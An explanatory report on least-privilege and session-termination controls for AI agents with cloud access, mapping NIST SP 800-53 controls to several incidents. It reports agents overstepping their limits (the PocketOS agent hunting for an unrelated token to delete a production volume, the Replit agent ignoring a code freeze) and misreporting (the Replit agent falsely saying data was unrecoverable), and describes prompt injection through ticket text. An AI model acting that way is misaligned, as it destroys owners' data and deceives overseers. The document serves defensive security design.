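# Least-privilege and session-termination controls for AI agents with access to cloud accounts

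## What access does an AI agent have to a cloud account?

A cloud account holds a customer's servers, disks, databases and other computing resources at a provider such as Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure or Google Cloud. The customer creates, changes and deletes these resources by sending requests to the provider. People send the requests by hand or with scripts, and companies now also give this work to AI agents. An agent is software in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools to reach a goal, usually stated in ordinary language.

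An AI agent with permission to delete disks in a cloud account can delete the wrong one. Least-privilege controls limit what the agent may do in the account, and session-termination controls end its access after a set time or on command. Both kinds of control are older than AI agents, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology lists them in SP 800-53, its catalogue of security controls.

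Suppose a company asks an agent to delete the unused test disks in an account. The account holds 8 test disks and 32 production disks, which the company's customers depend on. The task takes 20 minutes, and the agent spends most of that time finding out which disks are unused. It can send 5 delete requests a second.

### The path of a request

The model inside an agent only produces text, so another program has to turn its choices into requests. That program gives the model a list of tools, each with a description and the inputs it takes. The model writes a structured call that names a tool and fills in the inputs. The program executes the call and returns the result, which the model uses to choose its next step. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) treats the tool call as the moment that matters for security. It argues that a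 system should check authority for each action at that point, instead of relying on a broad credential that the agent received at the start.

Agents reach many of their tools through an MCP server, a program that offers tools using a common standard, the Model Context Protocol. AWS runs one for its customers. One of its tools, call_aws, can execute any of more than 15,000 operations with the user's existing credentials, as AWS announced in 2026. The tool itself therefore does little to restrict what an agent can do. A model that can call it to list disks can also call it to delete them, unless a later check blocks the request.

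A principal is any identity, human or software, that can make requests to the account, and a credential is a secret or signed token that proves which principal is making a request. In the AWS arrangement, a small program on the user's machine can sign the agent's calls with the user's credentials and pass them on. The MCP server verifies the signature on each call and forwards the call to the service that manages the disks. The model can therefore use the credential without seeing the secret.

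The cloud provider decides whether to allow or deny each request. AWS's *How IAM works* describes how the company's Identity and Access Management (IAM) system does this. IAM first matches the credential to a principal. It then assembles what AWS calls the request context, which consists of the action (delete), the resource (disk 17, say), the principal, circumstances such as the time and the sender's network address, and data about the resource, such as its labels. Next it looks up the policies that apply. A policy is a written rule that allows or denies requests, and a permission is the right to perform one kind of operation on one resource or set of resources. IAM denies requests by default, so disk 17 is deleted only if some policy allows it and no policy explicitly denies it.

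The request context doesn't record what the user asked for, so IAM can check whether a principal may delete disk 17 but not whether anyone wanted it deleted. Surapani and colleagues attribute this difficulty to the fact that the model that chooses the action, the user who requested the task, the program that holds the credential and the service that receives the request may all be different.

Some credentials work until someone revokes them. Others come from a role, which is an identity with its own permissions that a person or program takes on for a limited time. According to AWS's *IAM roles*, a role belongs to no single person and has no password or permanent key. Whoever takes it on receives temporary credentials for one session, the period of access that one grant of credentials allows. When the session ends, requests with those credentials fail, and AWS does not let anyone extend the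 credentials past that point.

### Least privilege

The case for narrow permissions goes back to 1975, when Saltzer and Schroeder listed eight design principles for shared computers in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. One of them is least privilege, which means that every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job." Their main reason was that this limits the damage from an accident or error, so the principle applies even when there is no attacker. They added that if fewer programs hold a privilege, there are fewer to investigate after someone misuses it.

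For the disk task, the agent needs permission to list the disks, to read whatever shows which are in use, and to delete test disks, but not production disks. With permission to delete any disk, it could delete all 40 in 8 seconds, compared with only 8 disks if its permission covered just test disks. Those 8 may include one that a colleague still needs, because a policy can easily limit deletion to test disks but not to unused ones.

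### How an agent differs from a script and from an employee

To follow Saltzer and Schroeder's rule, somebody has to know what the job requires. For a script, they can find out by reading it. A script that deletes test disks contains a request to list disks and a request to delete them, so an administrator can grant permission for those requests and nothing else.

*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) compares an AI agent with a phone app. An app's developer chooses permissions for a fixed purpose, and a reviewer can check them against the app's code. An agent has no such code to check them against, only a task in natural language, which can change halfway. In the paper's example, a user tells an agent to comment on one issue on GitLab, a site for managing software projects. Least privilege for that task is access to the one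 issue and the right to write in its comment box. The user then asks for a summary of the same issue, which requires a different set of permissions. Nobody could have specified either set before the user typed the request.

The same prompt can also yield different outputs. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that if a safeguard works 99% of the time, an attacker can exploit the 1% of cases in which it fails. An instruction in the prompt such as "leave the production disks alone" is this kind of safeguard because it only makes deletion less likely, while a policy that denies the deletion blocks every attempt.

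Like agents, employees do not follow a fixed program, and companies have given them accounts for decades. But an employee who deletes disks by hand has some chance of noticing the first mistake before making the second, and 8 seconds leaves little time for that. An employee also has an account, so the logs show who took each action, but an agent often has no account of its own by default. When a user connects an agent to the AWS server by signing in, the agent acts under that user's identity. AWS says that signing in adds no permissions beyond the user's own, but the agent can use all of those unless a policy restricts it.

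When an agent uses a user's credentials, it is hard to tell afterwards which of them did what. *Agent attribution via Trusted Identity Propagation* (Steele, 2026) addresses this problem for agents that run on an engineer's laptop on the engineer's behalf. Its remedy relies on coding agents usually being identifiable. Several of them leave an identifying number where the programs they start can read it, and the company's sign-in system can pass that number on to the AWS logs. AWS's own server also marks each request that comes through it, so a policy can stop an agent from deleting something that the same user may delete by hand. AWS demonstrates this with stored files. Requests are not marked if the agent bypasses the server and runs the ordinary command-line tool with the user's credentials.

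Agents' default access is beginning to change. AWS's chief executive, Matt Garman, wrote on November 23, 2026 that an agent working for an employee should inherit at most that employee's permissions, and he expects many jobs to need less, according to Observer's *Amazon Security Chief Stephen Schmidt on What Customers Really Want* (2026). ITPro's *Trust and security top of mind* (2026) reported that AWS announced a service the following week that gives every agent and sub-agent a verifiable identity. A preview feature that distinguishes agents running under the same role covers two AWS services so far, according to Biometric Update's *AWS, Seon and Authsignal introduce new tools to identify, authenticate AI agents*.

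### Error, manipulation and theft

If the agent has permission over all 40 disks, it can delete a production disk by mistake, without any attack. A production disk with a name like "orders-test-old" looks disposable, and a model that is trying to be thorough may delete it. The deletion at the software company PocketOS was this kind of mistake.

Someone can also manipulate the agent through prompt injection, which means placing text in material the agent reads to make it follow their instructions. To find out which disks are unused, the agent reads labels, tickets and documentation, so anyone who can write in those places can try to instruct it. A comment on an old ticket might state that the company has moved to new storage and that all the disks in the account should be deleted. The person who wrote the comment doesn't need a credential for the account, because the agent would use its own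 to delete the disks.

Programmers encountered this pattern long before language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true" story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its compiler, a program that translates other programs into machine code, kept usage statistics in a file in its own directory, so the operating system let it write to that directory. The company's billing records were in the same directory. Users could name a file for the compiler's debugging output, and one user named the billing file. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system let it overwrite the records.

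The compiler was a deputy with authority from two sources, its own license and the user's. According to Hardy, it used its own authority to carry out the user's request because it had no way to keep the two apart. Surapani and colleagues classify prompt injection as a variant of the same failure, in which an agent acts on untrusted content with the authority of the user who set the task.

Hardy's solution was to replace file names with capabilities, tokens that identify a file and carry the right to write to it. Without a capability for the billing file, the user could not have directed the compiler to write there. This solution is harder to apply cleanly to agents because a tool's documentation is also outside text, and it has to change what an agent does for the agent to learn to use the tool. Christodorescu and colleagues distinguish useful instructions from injected ones by where the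 text came from and how much it changes the task, but they add that current agents have trouble establishing where a text came from.

In the remaining case, a thief copies the credential, perhaps from a file on a laptop, and sends requests from another machine. The agent is not involved in these requests, so improving its prompts or model does not prevent them.

IAM receives much the same request from a valid principal to delete disk 17, whether the sender is a thief, an agent that has made a mistake, or an agent that has been manipulated. The thief's request may come from an unusual network address, which a policy can take into account, but the agent's mistaken and manipulated requests can be identical in every field. A policy that does not cover disk 17 blocks all three, so narrow permissions are useful even when nobody can predict what will go wrong.

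### Limits of scope and limits of time

Permissions set the scope of an agent's access, and the session sets its length. How much each of them helps depends on how fast the harm proceeds. Let *N* be the number of disks that the permissions cover, *r* the rate at which someone can harm them, and *t* the time for which the credential still works. The number of disks lost cannot exceed the smaller of two quantities:

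min(*N*, *r* × *t*)

In a 20-minute session the agent can send 6,000 delete requests, and the account holds 40 disks. At that rate the agent could delete every disk in 8 seconds, so a time limit would protect some of them only if it ended the session sooner, which is too short for a 20-minute task. Only a smaller *N* therefore helps against fast deletion.

Copying is slower. A thief with permission to read all the disks might need half an hour to copy each one.

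| Harm | Disks in scope | Rate | Time left | Most disks lost or copied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion, all disks in scope | 40 | 5 a second | 20 minutes | 40 |
| Deletion, test disks in scope | 8 | 5 a second | 20 minutes | 8 |
| Copying, short session | 40 | 2 an hour | 20 minutes | 0 complete |
| Copying, long session | 40 | 2 an hour | 12 hours | 24 |

If a credential is stolen, *t* starts when the thief first uses it. If the session ended with the task and the thief tries the credential an hour later, *t* and the loss are both zero, however fast the attacker or broad the permissions. Saltzer and Schroeder had noted that expiry dates on passwords similarly limit how long a compromised password is useful. Limiting scope therefore reduces fast harm, while limiting session length reduces slow harm and the use of stolen credentials. Session limits work this way only if neither the agent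 nor the thief can use the session to obtain new credentials.

A small *N* also limits slow harm, but a time limit is still useful because narrowing the scope requires knowing what the task needs, and for an agent this is often unknown at the start. Setting a time limit requires only a rough idea of how long the task will last.

Revoking a credential or permission before it expires also shortens *t*. Saltzer and Schroeder noted that letting a user finish may be unacceptable once the owner has realized what is at stake, but that cutting the user off at once may also do damage. Revocation can also be too slow. With the disks, a person who notices the first wrong deletion and revokes the credential a minute later is 52 seconds too late.

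## What has gone wrong when agents held too much access?

### PocketOS

On April 24, 2026, an AI agent deleted the production database that PocketOS kept with the cloud provider Railway. PocketOS is a small company whose software car rental firms use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. Its founder, Jer Crane, described the deletion in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* (2026) about 30 hours later, when the data still seemed lost. Mahmoud Abdelwahab gave Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, after Railway had recovered the data.

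The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. It was working on a routine task in staging, a copy of the system that developers use for testing. According to Crane, it came across a credential that didn't match and tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, which is Railway's term for a disk. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, but it looked for a credential that would let it do so and found a token in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created this token to add and remove web domains with Railway's command-line tool. The agent used it to send one delete request to Railway's API, the interface programs use to give the provider instructions. Railway carried out the request without asking for confirmation, and the whole incident took 9 seconds.

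The token allowed far more than managing domains. Abdelwahab confirms that it was long-lived and gave access to everything in the account, the broadest level Railway offers. He and Crane disagree about whether PocketOS could have used a narrower one. Crane writes that every Railway token has full powers. Abdelwahab replies that customers can limit a token to a single workspace, project or project environment, but concedes that the steps for creating a token didn't make this obvious.

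Abdelwahab and Crane are partly talking about different limits, because Railway's levels restrict where a token works and Crane wanted to restrict what it can do. A token limited to the staging environment could not have deleted a production volume. But if the domains belonged to production, a production token might still have allowed the deletion, because Abdelwahab mentions finer permissions only for apps that other companies build on Railway.

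Railway stored a volume's backups in the volume itself, so the backups disappeared too, and the latest copy PocketOS could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect rental cars, and the rental firms had no record of them. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

Railway's chief executive told Crane on April 27 that the company had recovered the data, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data back* (2026). Railway keeps "disaster backups" for all customers at another site, but PocketOS could hardly have counted on this. In the support thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a Railway employee told another customer, whose volume had been deleted on April 13, that deletion through the API was immediate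 and permanent. Users who deleted resources by hand on Railway's web dashboard already had 48 hours to undo the deletion.

Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to deletions through the API, and it also delays the deletion of backups. A later support thread, meirelon's *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, shows Railway keeping a customer's deleted volume for 48 hours and emailing a link to restore it. Crane alerted Railway within 10 minutes, so with this delay PocketOS could have cancelled the deletion the same afternoon.

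Crane says the agent also had written rules against destructive actions, in both Cursor's standing instructions and PocketOS's own project rules. The rule that the agent later quoted was about git, a tool for tracking versions of code, so it did not literally cover disks, though its purpose is clear enough. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked. This explanation, which Crane calls a confession, is weak evidence of why the agent acted, because a model asked about a past action composes a plausible account that may not match the process that led to the action.

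More importantly, nobody gave the agent the domain token for this task. Its access included every credential it could read on the machine, so limiting its official credential would not have been enough. In the disk example, a role that covers only the 8 test disks offers little protection if a file on the same laptop contains a token for all 40.

A time limit could therefore have helped, even though the deletion took only seconds. If the token had expired once Crane finished the domain work, the agent would have found a credential that no longer worked. Expiry protects against a thief who tries an old credential in the same way.

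### Replit

In July 2025, an agent on Replit, a platform where people build and host apps by describing what they want, deleted a database with records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,190 companies. Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, had been building an app there for nine days. The Replit agent had a connection to live data from the start, whereas the agent at PocketOS had to search for a way into production.

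In its account of the incident, SaaStr calls the shared database the biggest problem. Replit used one database for both development and the published app, but Lemkin's team had assumed there were two. Any change the agent made to the database while building the app therefore affected the live records. The agent ran destructive commands after some queries returned no results.

Lemkin had declared a code freeze and warned the agent eleven times, in capital letters, not to change anything. But the freeze existed only as text in the conversation. SaaStr says users had no way to enforce one on Replit, so the agent's connection to the database worked as before.

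The agent then told Lemkin that he could not restore an earlier version of the database. Fortune (2025) reported that this was false and that he recovered the data himself. Had he believed the agent, he might have given up on data that still existed. He told Fortune that he would now challenge such a statement. The provider's records are a better source on whether a deletion is permanent than the agent that just made it.

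Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that such a deletion "should never be possible" and announced separate databases for development and production. According to Replit's documentation, the agent and the published app now both find their database through a setting called DATABASE_URL, which has a different value in each place. In the agent's sessions it points to the development database, so an agent that makes the same mistake destroys test data. Masad also promised easier restoration and a mode in which the agent can only plan. SaaStr welcomed the planning mode but doubted that it would enforce a freeze.

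### DataTalks.Club

Separating test resources from production is harder when the same tool manages both. Alexey Grigorev runs DataTalks.Club, which offers free courses in data engineering and machine learning. He kept its course platform on AWS and managed it with Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud resources to match a written description. Terraform records the resources it manages in a state file. If the file is missing, Terraform runs as if no resources exist. If someone replaces the file with another, Terraform acts on the resources listed in the new one.

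On February 26, 2026, Grigorev was using the agent Claude Code to move the website of a new project to AWS. Grigorev, in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More for AWS* (2026), and a later interview, Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, describe what happened:

1. Grigorev decided to add the new site to the existing Terraform setup, which saved perhaps $5 to $10 a month. The agent advised him to keep the two projects separate.
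2. He was working on a new laptop, and the state file was still on the old one. Terraform therefore planned to create about a hundred resources instead of five or six. The agent was running in a mode that skips requests for permission, so it had begun creating them before he stopped it.
3. He told the agent to delete only the new duplicates and to leave production alone. It started to do this one resource at a time.
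4. Meanwhile he copied the old Terraform folder to the new laptop and pointed the agent to it. The agent unpacked the folder and overwrote the current state file with the old one, which listed the whole course platform. Grigorev didn't notice.
5. The agent suggested that it would be simpler to run "terraform destroy", which deletes everything in the state file. Grigorev thought this made sense and let it go ahead.

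The command deleted the database, the private network, the load balancers and the servers that ran the platform. Grigorev does not name the AWS credential used for these commands, but it evidently allowed the agent to delete all of production. The database held two and a half years of homework, projects and leaderboard entries. AWS also deleted the database's automatic backups, which Grigorev had not expected.

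He upgraded to a support plan that adds about 10% to his AWS bill, and AWS staff found a backup he could not see. They restored it 24 hours after the deletion, including one table with 1,943,200 rows.

Fortune (2026) traced the loss to a small setup mistake on the new laptop. That mistake explains the duplicates, but the loss also required the swapped state file, Grigorev's approval of the destroy command, and a credential that gave the agent access to production while it was working on another project.

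An approval offers little protection if the person giving it doesn't know what it covers. Grigorev thought he was approving the deletion of some duplicates, and he couldn't tell from the command "terraform destroy" that its effect had changed a few minutes earlier. A plan listing the resources to be deleted would have included the production database. He now has Terraform produce this plan, reads it himself and runs the commands by hand. He has also turned on deletion protection, which makes AWS refuse to delete the database until someone turns it off, and he keeps backups that Terraform does not manage.

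He did not move production to a separate AWS account. He told Rootly that he would if he had a team, but he thinks the extra work is not worth it for one person.

### The Kiro interruption at AWS

AWS has had a similar incident, but its details are disputed. In February 2026 the Financial Times, citing four people familiar with the matter, reported a 13-hour interruption to an AWS system in mid-December 2025. According to the report, engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool, make changes, and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment". The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* (2026) describes the report and Amazon's response.

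According to the Financial Times, AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the engineer using them and gave them the same permissions. The engineers in this case did not need the second person's approval that such changes normally required. Amazon told the newspaper that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected", and in its published reply, it attributed the interruption to a misconfigured role. It also told the newspaper that Kiro requests authorization by default before acting.

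The interruption affected Cost Explorer, which customers use to analyze their AWS bills, in one of two regions in mainland China. Amazon calls it brief, without giving a duration, and says no customer contacted the company about it. Neither side mentions lost data. The Financial Times also reported a second incident involving another of Amazon's AI tools. A senior AWS employee told the newspaper of at least two production outages, but Amazon calls the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false".

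Afterwards AWS made peer review mandatory for production access, which would give a colleague a chance to reject a plan to delete a live environment. A role with narrower permissions would have blocked the plan without depending on the reviewer's attention, but only if the engineer's task did not itself require permission to delete.

### Failures of AI or of access management

Amazon told the Financial Times that the involvement of AI tools was a coincidence, since any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. Some security executives took a similar view of PocketOS. In ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took for an AI agent to wipe a startup's database* (2026), Darren Guccione, chief executive of Keeper Security, called the incident "an access control failure enabled by unconstrained autonomy", and Aaron Rose of the security company Check Point argued that each agent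 needs its own account with minimal permissions. Crane blamed both Cursor, for an agent that broke its rules, and Railway, for letting a single request destroy so much, while Grigorev blamed himself.

Most of these sources have a stake in the answer. Amazon sells Kiro, Crane had already contacted lawyers, and Guccione and Rose work for companies that sell security products. Grigorev's verdict goes against his own interest, which makes it more credible, though he also says he doesn't want to give up a tool that saves him so much time.

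Amazon is right that a person could have done the same damage, since IAM applies the same policies to an engineer and to an agent using the engineer's role. But a developer with a mismatched credential in staging is unlikely to search unrelated files for another token and use it to delete a disk. Companies may have left permissions too broad for years without harm because employees had no reason to use the extra access. Abdelwahab makes a related point about Railway's API, which treated the agent's request like one from a deployment script. He argues that a person who types a delete command knows why, while an agent works from an interpretation of its task that can drift.

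Amazon also said that it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but it gave no figures in its statements. The other cases are good evidence of how such losses happen, but almost no evidence of how often. They became known because something went badly wrong, and nobody has counted how many tasks agents completed with equally broad access and no damage.

The Decoder finds Amazon's explanation hard to reconcile with its decision to make review mandatory only after the interruption. If one engineer's role could bring down a service without a second person's approval, Amazon's process was at fault as well as the engineer's actions. Amazon describes the event as both "user error" and "misconfigured access controls", but the new safeguard fits the second description better.

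The dispute matters for liability and for deciding which agents to trust, but it matters less for choosing safeguards, on which the people involved largely agree. Crane wants limits built into tokens and APIs because a model may not follow instructions. Grigorev told Rootly that an agent should have no way to reach production, since a capable agent that finds a command blocked may get the same result another way. Narrower permissions block a wrong deletion whatever its cause. They do less when the agent's job is to delete things in production, because the agent then has to judge which disk to delete.

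### The theft of Salesloft Drift's tokens

In August 2025, the credentials of Drift, an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites, caused widespread harm, although no agent made a mistake. Drift's maker, Salesloft, let customers connect it to Salesforce, where many companies keep their sales and support records. For each connection, Salesloft held OAuth tokens, which let one application use data in another on a customer's behalf.

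The thieves got into Salesloft's GitHub account between March and June 2025. They then reached Drift's AWS environment and took the tokens, according to an investigation reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *Salesloft* (2025). SpecterOps' *The Salesloft–Drift Breach* (2025) attributes the move from GitHub to AWS to secrets that Salesloft kept in GitHub, but CyberScoop noted that Salesloft itself had not explained it.

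Larsen, Lin and colleagues found in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (2025) that the thieves used the tokens to export large amounts of data from customers' Salesforce accounts from August 8 to at least August 18. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 organizations that might be affected. The thieves then searched the data for passwords and long-term AWS access keys, which work until someone revokes them, so a token for a chat product could lead to access to a customer's cloud account.

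Salesloft and Salesforce revoked Drift's tokens on August 20. In a notice that day, Salesloft asked customers to reconnect Drift but did not mention that anyone had stolen tokens (Krebs on Security, 2025). Many customers therefore had little reason to replace the passwords and keys in their Salesforce records until Google issued a public warning on August 26. On August 28, Google established that the thieves had also taken tokens for Drift's email connection and had used them on August 9 to read a very small number of accounts. Google then revoked those tokens too.

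The length of access mattered far more here than at PocketOS, because copying records from hundreds of companies takes time. Shortening the life of access tokens alone would have changed little, because the thieves had also stolen refresh tokens, which can be used to obtain new access tokens when the old ones expire. If the refresh tokens had expired too, the thieves would have had to return to Drift's AWS environment for more, which would have slowed them down and given Salesloft another chance to notice.

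Narrower permissions would also have reduced the loss. The records the thieves queried included support cases, where customers may paste passwords and keys. If the Drift connection had lacked access to support cases, the thieves could not have used it to read them. Since the incident, Salesloft has shortened sessions on its internal systems and cut privileges to the minimum each function needs.

### The limit missing in each case

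In the table, "prevented" means the limit alone would have stopped the harm, and "reduced" means some harm would still have occurred. These are judgments based on the published accounts, and the ones on Kiro are the least certain because Amazon has not described the role in detail. A separate identity appears only once in the table. It blocks nothing by itself, but it lets a company give an agent fewer permissions than the engineer who uses it.

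| Case | Missing limit | Effect on the harm |
|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | Scope: a token that could only manage domains | Prevented |
| PocketOS | Time: a token that expired after the work on domains | Prevented, if it had expired before April 24 |
| PocketOS | Recovery: a 48-hour delay on deletions through the API | Reduced to a short outage |
| Replit | Scope: a development database separate from the live one | Prevented |
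| DataTalks.Club | Scope: no access to production from the new project | Prevented |
| DataTalks.Club | Approval: a person reads the list of resources before deletion | Prevented, if the reader noticed the database |
| DataTalks.Club | Recovery: backups that survive deletion of the database | Reduced to a shorter outage |
| Kiro | Identity: a role for the agent, narrower than the engineer's | Prevented, if the role could not delete the environment |
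| Kiro | Approval: a second person reviews the change | Prevented, if the reviewer rejected it |
| Salesloft Drift | Time: refresh tokens that expire soon | Reduced |
| Salesloft Drift | Scope: no access to support cases | Reduced |

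## What does NIST SP 800-53 ask for, and does it fit agents?

Most of the limits missing in these five cases were already in a US government catalogue when the losses happened. NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), usually cited as SP 800-53, groups safeguards, called controls, into 20 families. The access control family includes least privilege (AC-6) and session termination (AC-12).

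NIST wrote the catalogue under the Federal Information Security Modernization Act, and US federal agencies have to use it. National security systems are exempt unless the officials in charge of them adopt it. Cloud providers that sell to federal agencies meet a version of it through FedRAMP, the government's program for approving cloud services. For everyone else, including small companies like PocketOS, it is voluntary.

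NIST keeps the controls technology-neutral, so they can apply to agents without mentioning them. A release on August 27, 2025 added three items on how developers build and repair software, according to NIST. It did not change the text of AC-2, AC-3, AC-5, AC-6 or AC-12, which was written before companies gave agents access to their cloud accounts.

### How a control works

AC-12 is a single sentence requiring the organization to "automatically terminate a user session after" conditions or events that the organization fills in itself. A discussion then explains the control and gives examples. Enhancements, numbered in brackets, add to the basic requirement. For instance, AC-12(1) requires a way for users to log out.

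An organization doesn't have to adopt the whole catalogue. In a companion volume, SP 800-53B, NIST sorts controls into low, moderate and high baselines, depending on how much harm a failure of the system would cause. The organization starts from a baseline and then adds or drops controls to suit its risks. AC-12 is in the moderate and high baselines, according to UpGuard, a security company.

An organization can comply with a control and still have little protection, because it fills in the blanks itself. For example, it could set AC-12's condition to 12 hours of inactivity, but an agent that sends one request every 11 hours would then keep its session indefinitely.

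AC-6 allows only the access that is "necessary to accomplish assigned organizational tasks", and it leaves the organization to work out what each task needs. Only its enhancements contain blanks for the organization to fill in.

### Does an agent count as a user?

AC-12 applies to "user" sessions, so it matters whether an agent is a user. NIST's glossary defines a user as an individual, or a process acting on behalf of an individual, with authorization to access a system. AC-6 also covers users "or processes acting on behalf of users", and the discussion of AC-12 does the same for sessions. An agent that deletes disks because an employee asked it to is such a process, so both controls already cover it.

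The definition is harder to apply when a schedule or another agent, rather than a person, starts the run. Usually an individual set up the schedule or the first agent, but the organization has to have recorded who it was.

Some of the other controls mention only individuals. AC-2(13) requires an organization to disable the accounts of high-risk individuals within a set time of discovering the risk. NIST includes people "through whom adversaries will cause harm", and that description fits an agent that has just read an injected instruction well. But an auditor who reads "individuals" literally would not expect anyone to disable the agent's account. An organization that wants this protection has to include agents in its own policy.

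A deeper difficulty with "acting on behalf of" is that the phrase identifies whose authority a process uses, but not necessarily whose intentions it carries out. The two roughly match for an ordinary script, because it does what its author wrote. But the agent at PocketOS was acting on behalf of Crane's company when it deleted the database, even though nobody at the company wanted it to.

### Controls on what the agent may do

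Four enhancements of AC-6 are directly relevant to agents. AC-6(5) restricts privileged accounts, such as administrator accounts, to the people or roles the organization names. The simplest way to apply it is to leave agents off that list.

AC-6(7) requires the organization to review privileges at intervals it chooses and to remove those no longer needed. Quarterly reviews make sense for employees, whose jobs change slowly. An agent's task can change from one prompt to the next, as in the GitLab example from Christodorescu and colleagues, so a quarterly review would cover a role that has served hundreds of different tasks. Reviewers could still find permissions that no task used.

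AC-6(8) prevents software that the organization names from running with more privileges than the person who runs it. NIST is concerned that people could otherwise gain privileges indirectly, as happened with the compiler in Hardy's story. The same thing can happen if an MCP server holds an administrator's credential, because any employee who can talk to the agent can then have disks deleted. AC-6(8) would cap the agent at the employee's own permissions, but if the employee looks after all 40 disks, the agent could still delete all 40. Only AC-6 itself requires the company to limit the agent to 8 disks.

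The last of the four, AC-6(9), requires a log of privileged functions. NIST treats the log as a way to detect misuse by insiders and by outsiders who have taken over an account, but logging doesn't prevent a deletion.

AC-2 covers the accounts that principals use to get into a system (a different thing from the cloud account that holds the disks). The organization must appoint someone to manage accounts, approve new ones, monitor their use, and notify the manager when an account is no longer needed. Several enhancements suit agents surprisingly well:

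- AC-2(2) removes or disables temporary accounts automatically after a set time, instead of waiting for an administrator to get around to it.
- AC-2(3) disables accounts that have expired, have gone unused or no longer belong to anyone.
- AC-2(8) creates and deactivates accounts while the system is running, for entities that it did not know before. A company could use it to give each agent run an account of its own.
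- AC-2(11) restricts when and for how long an account may be used.

AC-5, separation of duties, requires the organization to decide which duties the same individual should not hold together and to set permissions accordingly. In the disk example, one such pair is labeling disks and deleting them. If the agent's policy lets it delete any disk labeled "test", and the agent can also change labels, it can label a production disk "test" and then delete it.

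NIST allows an organization to divide duties among roles as well as among people, so giving the two jobs to two agents would satisfy AC-5. The separation would be weaker than one between two employees. AC-5 is meant to make abuse difficult "without collusion", but two agents that run on the same model and read the same misleading ticket can make the same mistake without colluding. AC-3(2), dual authorization, avoids this by requiring two authorized individuals to approve an action. The peer review that AWS introduced after the Kiro interruption is close to dual authorization.

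### Controls on how access ends

AC-12 covers the logical session, which starts when a user, or a process acting for one, accesses the system. When the session ends, all processes associated with it end too, except those "specifically created by the user (i.e., session owner)" to continue afterwards. This exception is useful for a person who wants to log out while a long calculation keeps running.

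Whether an agent's job may continue after the session ends depends on who the session owner is. Suppose the disk agent schedules a nightly job that looks for unused disks. If the employee is the session owner, the job should end with the session, because the employee didn't create it. If the agent has its own account and counts as the owner, the job falls under the exception and keeps running. The second reading would let a manipulated agent schedule jobs that continue after its session is terminated. A company can prevent this by listing the jobs that may continue, or by ruling that none may.

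AC-12(3) causes a similar problem. It requires a warning before a session times out, and NIST suggests prompting users to continue the session. Unlike a person who has left the desk, an agent is always there to respond to the prompt, so the warning would have to go to the agent's owner.

An organization can withdraw access by ending a session or by changing permissions. AC-3(8) requires it to enforce such revocations according to timing rules that it sets. NIST notes that a revocation may take effect immediately or only when the user next tries to open the object. This timing matters more for an agent than for a person. If the rule allowed a minute for a revocation to take effect, the disk agent could send 300 more delete requests in that time. AC-2(6) describes the better arrangement, in which the system withdraws privileges at once, without users having to restart their sessions.

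SC-10 requires the system to close a network connection when the communications session ends or after a period of inactivity. This does little to stop an agent in a cloud account, because the agent can immediately open a new connection with the same credential. SC-23 protects the authenticity of sessions, for example against hijacking, and its enhancement SC-23(1) invalidates session identifiers at logout. SC-23(1) is more useful for agents than SC-10 because a copied identifier stops working once the session ends.

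The remaining controls concern credentials, which NIST calls authenticators:

- IA-5 covers their whole life, from issue to revocation. The organization must protect them from disclosure and must change or refresh them at set intervals or after certain events. IA-5(7) forbids unencrypted static credentials in applications and other stored files.
- IA-9 requires services and applications to identify and authenticate themselves before they communicate with users or with other services. The organization chooses which ones, so it could include its agents and MCP servers.
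- IA-11 requires users to authenticate again in circumstances that the organization defines, such as before a privileged function or after a fixed time.
- IA-13 requires identity providers and authorization servers, the systems that vouch for identities and issue access tokens.

Re-authentication under IA-11 makes sense for people because a password or fingerprint shows that the right person is still there. An agent presents the same stored secret as before, which shows only that the secret is still in place. The check works as intended if the system asks the agent's owner to re-authenticate instead.

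IA-13, the newest of these controls, was added in Release 5.1.1 along with three enhancements on keys and tokens (NIST, 2023). The control's text, reproduced in CSF Tools' *IA-13*, covers "non-person entity" identities as well as users and devices, so applying it doesn't require deciding whom a process is acting for. IA-13(3) covers token refresh, revocation, time limits and audience (the services that will accept a token). NIST's draft guidance on protecting tokens, IR 8587, builds on this release.

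But none of the baselines include IA-13, IA-9 or AC-3(8). An agency that adopts every control in the high baseline could therefore still have no rule for how fast a revocation takes effect or how long a token lasts, unless it adds those controls itself.

### A worked example

Suppose the company with the 40 disks writes the following statement for AC-6 and its enhancements:

- The agent uses a role created for this task, and no person or other agent uses that role.
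- The role can list all 40 disks, read their labels and usage records, and delete disks labeled "test".
- The role cannot change labels or policies, create credentials, take on another role or schedule jobs.
- The machine on which the agent runs holds no other credential that the agent can read.
- The owner of the disks reviews the role whenever the task changes, and at least every 30 days.
- The log records each delete request with the disk, the role and the agent run.

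For AC-12, it writes that the system ends the session as soon as one of these conditions holds:

- The task is complete, meaning that the agent has either deleted each of the 8 test disks or listed it as still in use.
- 60 minutes have passed since the session began.
- The agent has sent no request for 10 minutes and has no job running.
- Someone has disabled the owner's account.

When the session ends, its credentials stop working and no process that the agent started may continue.

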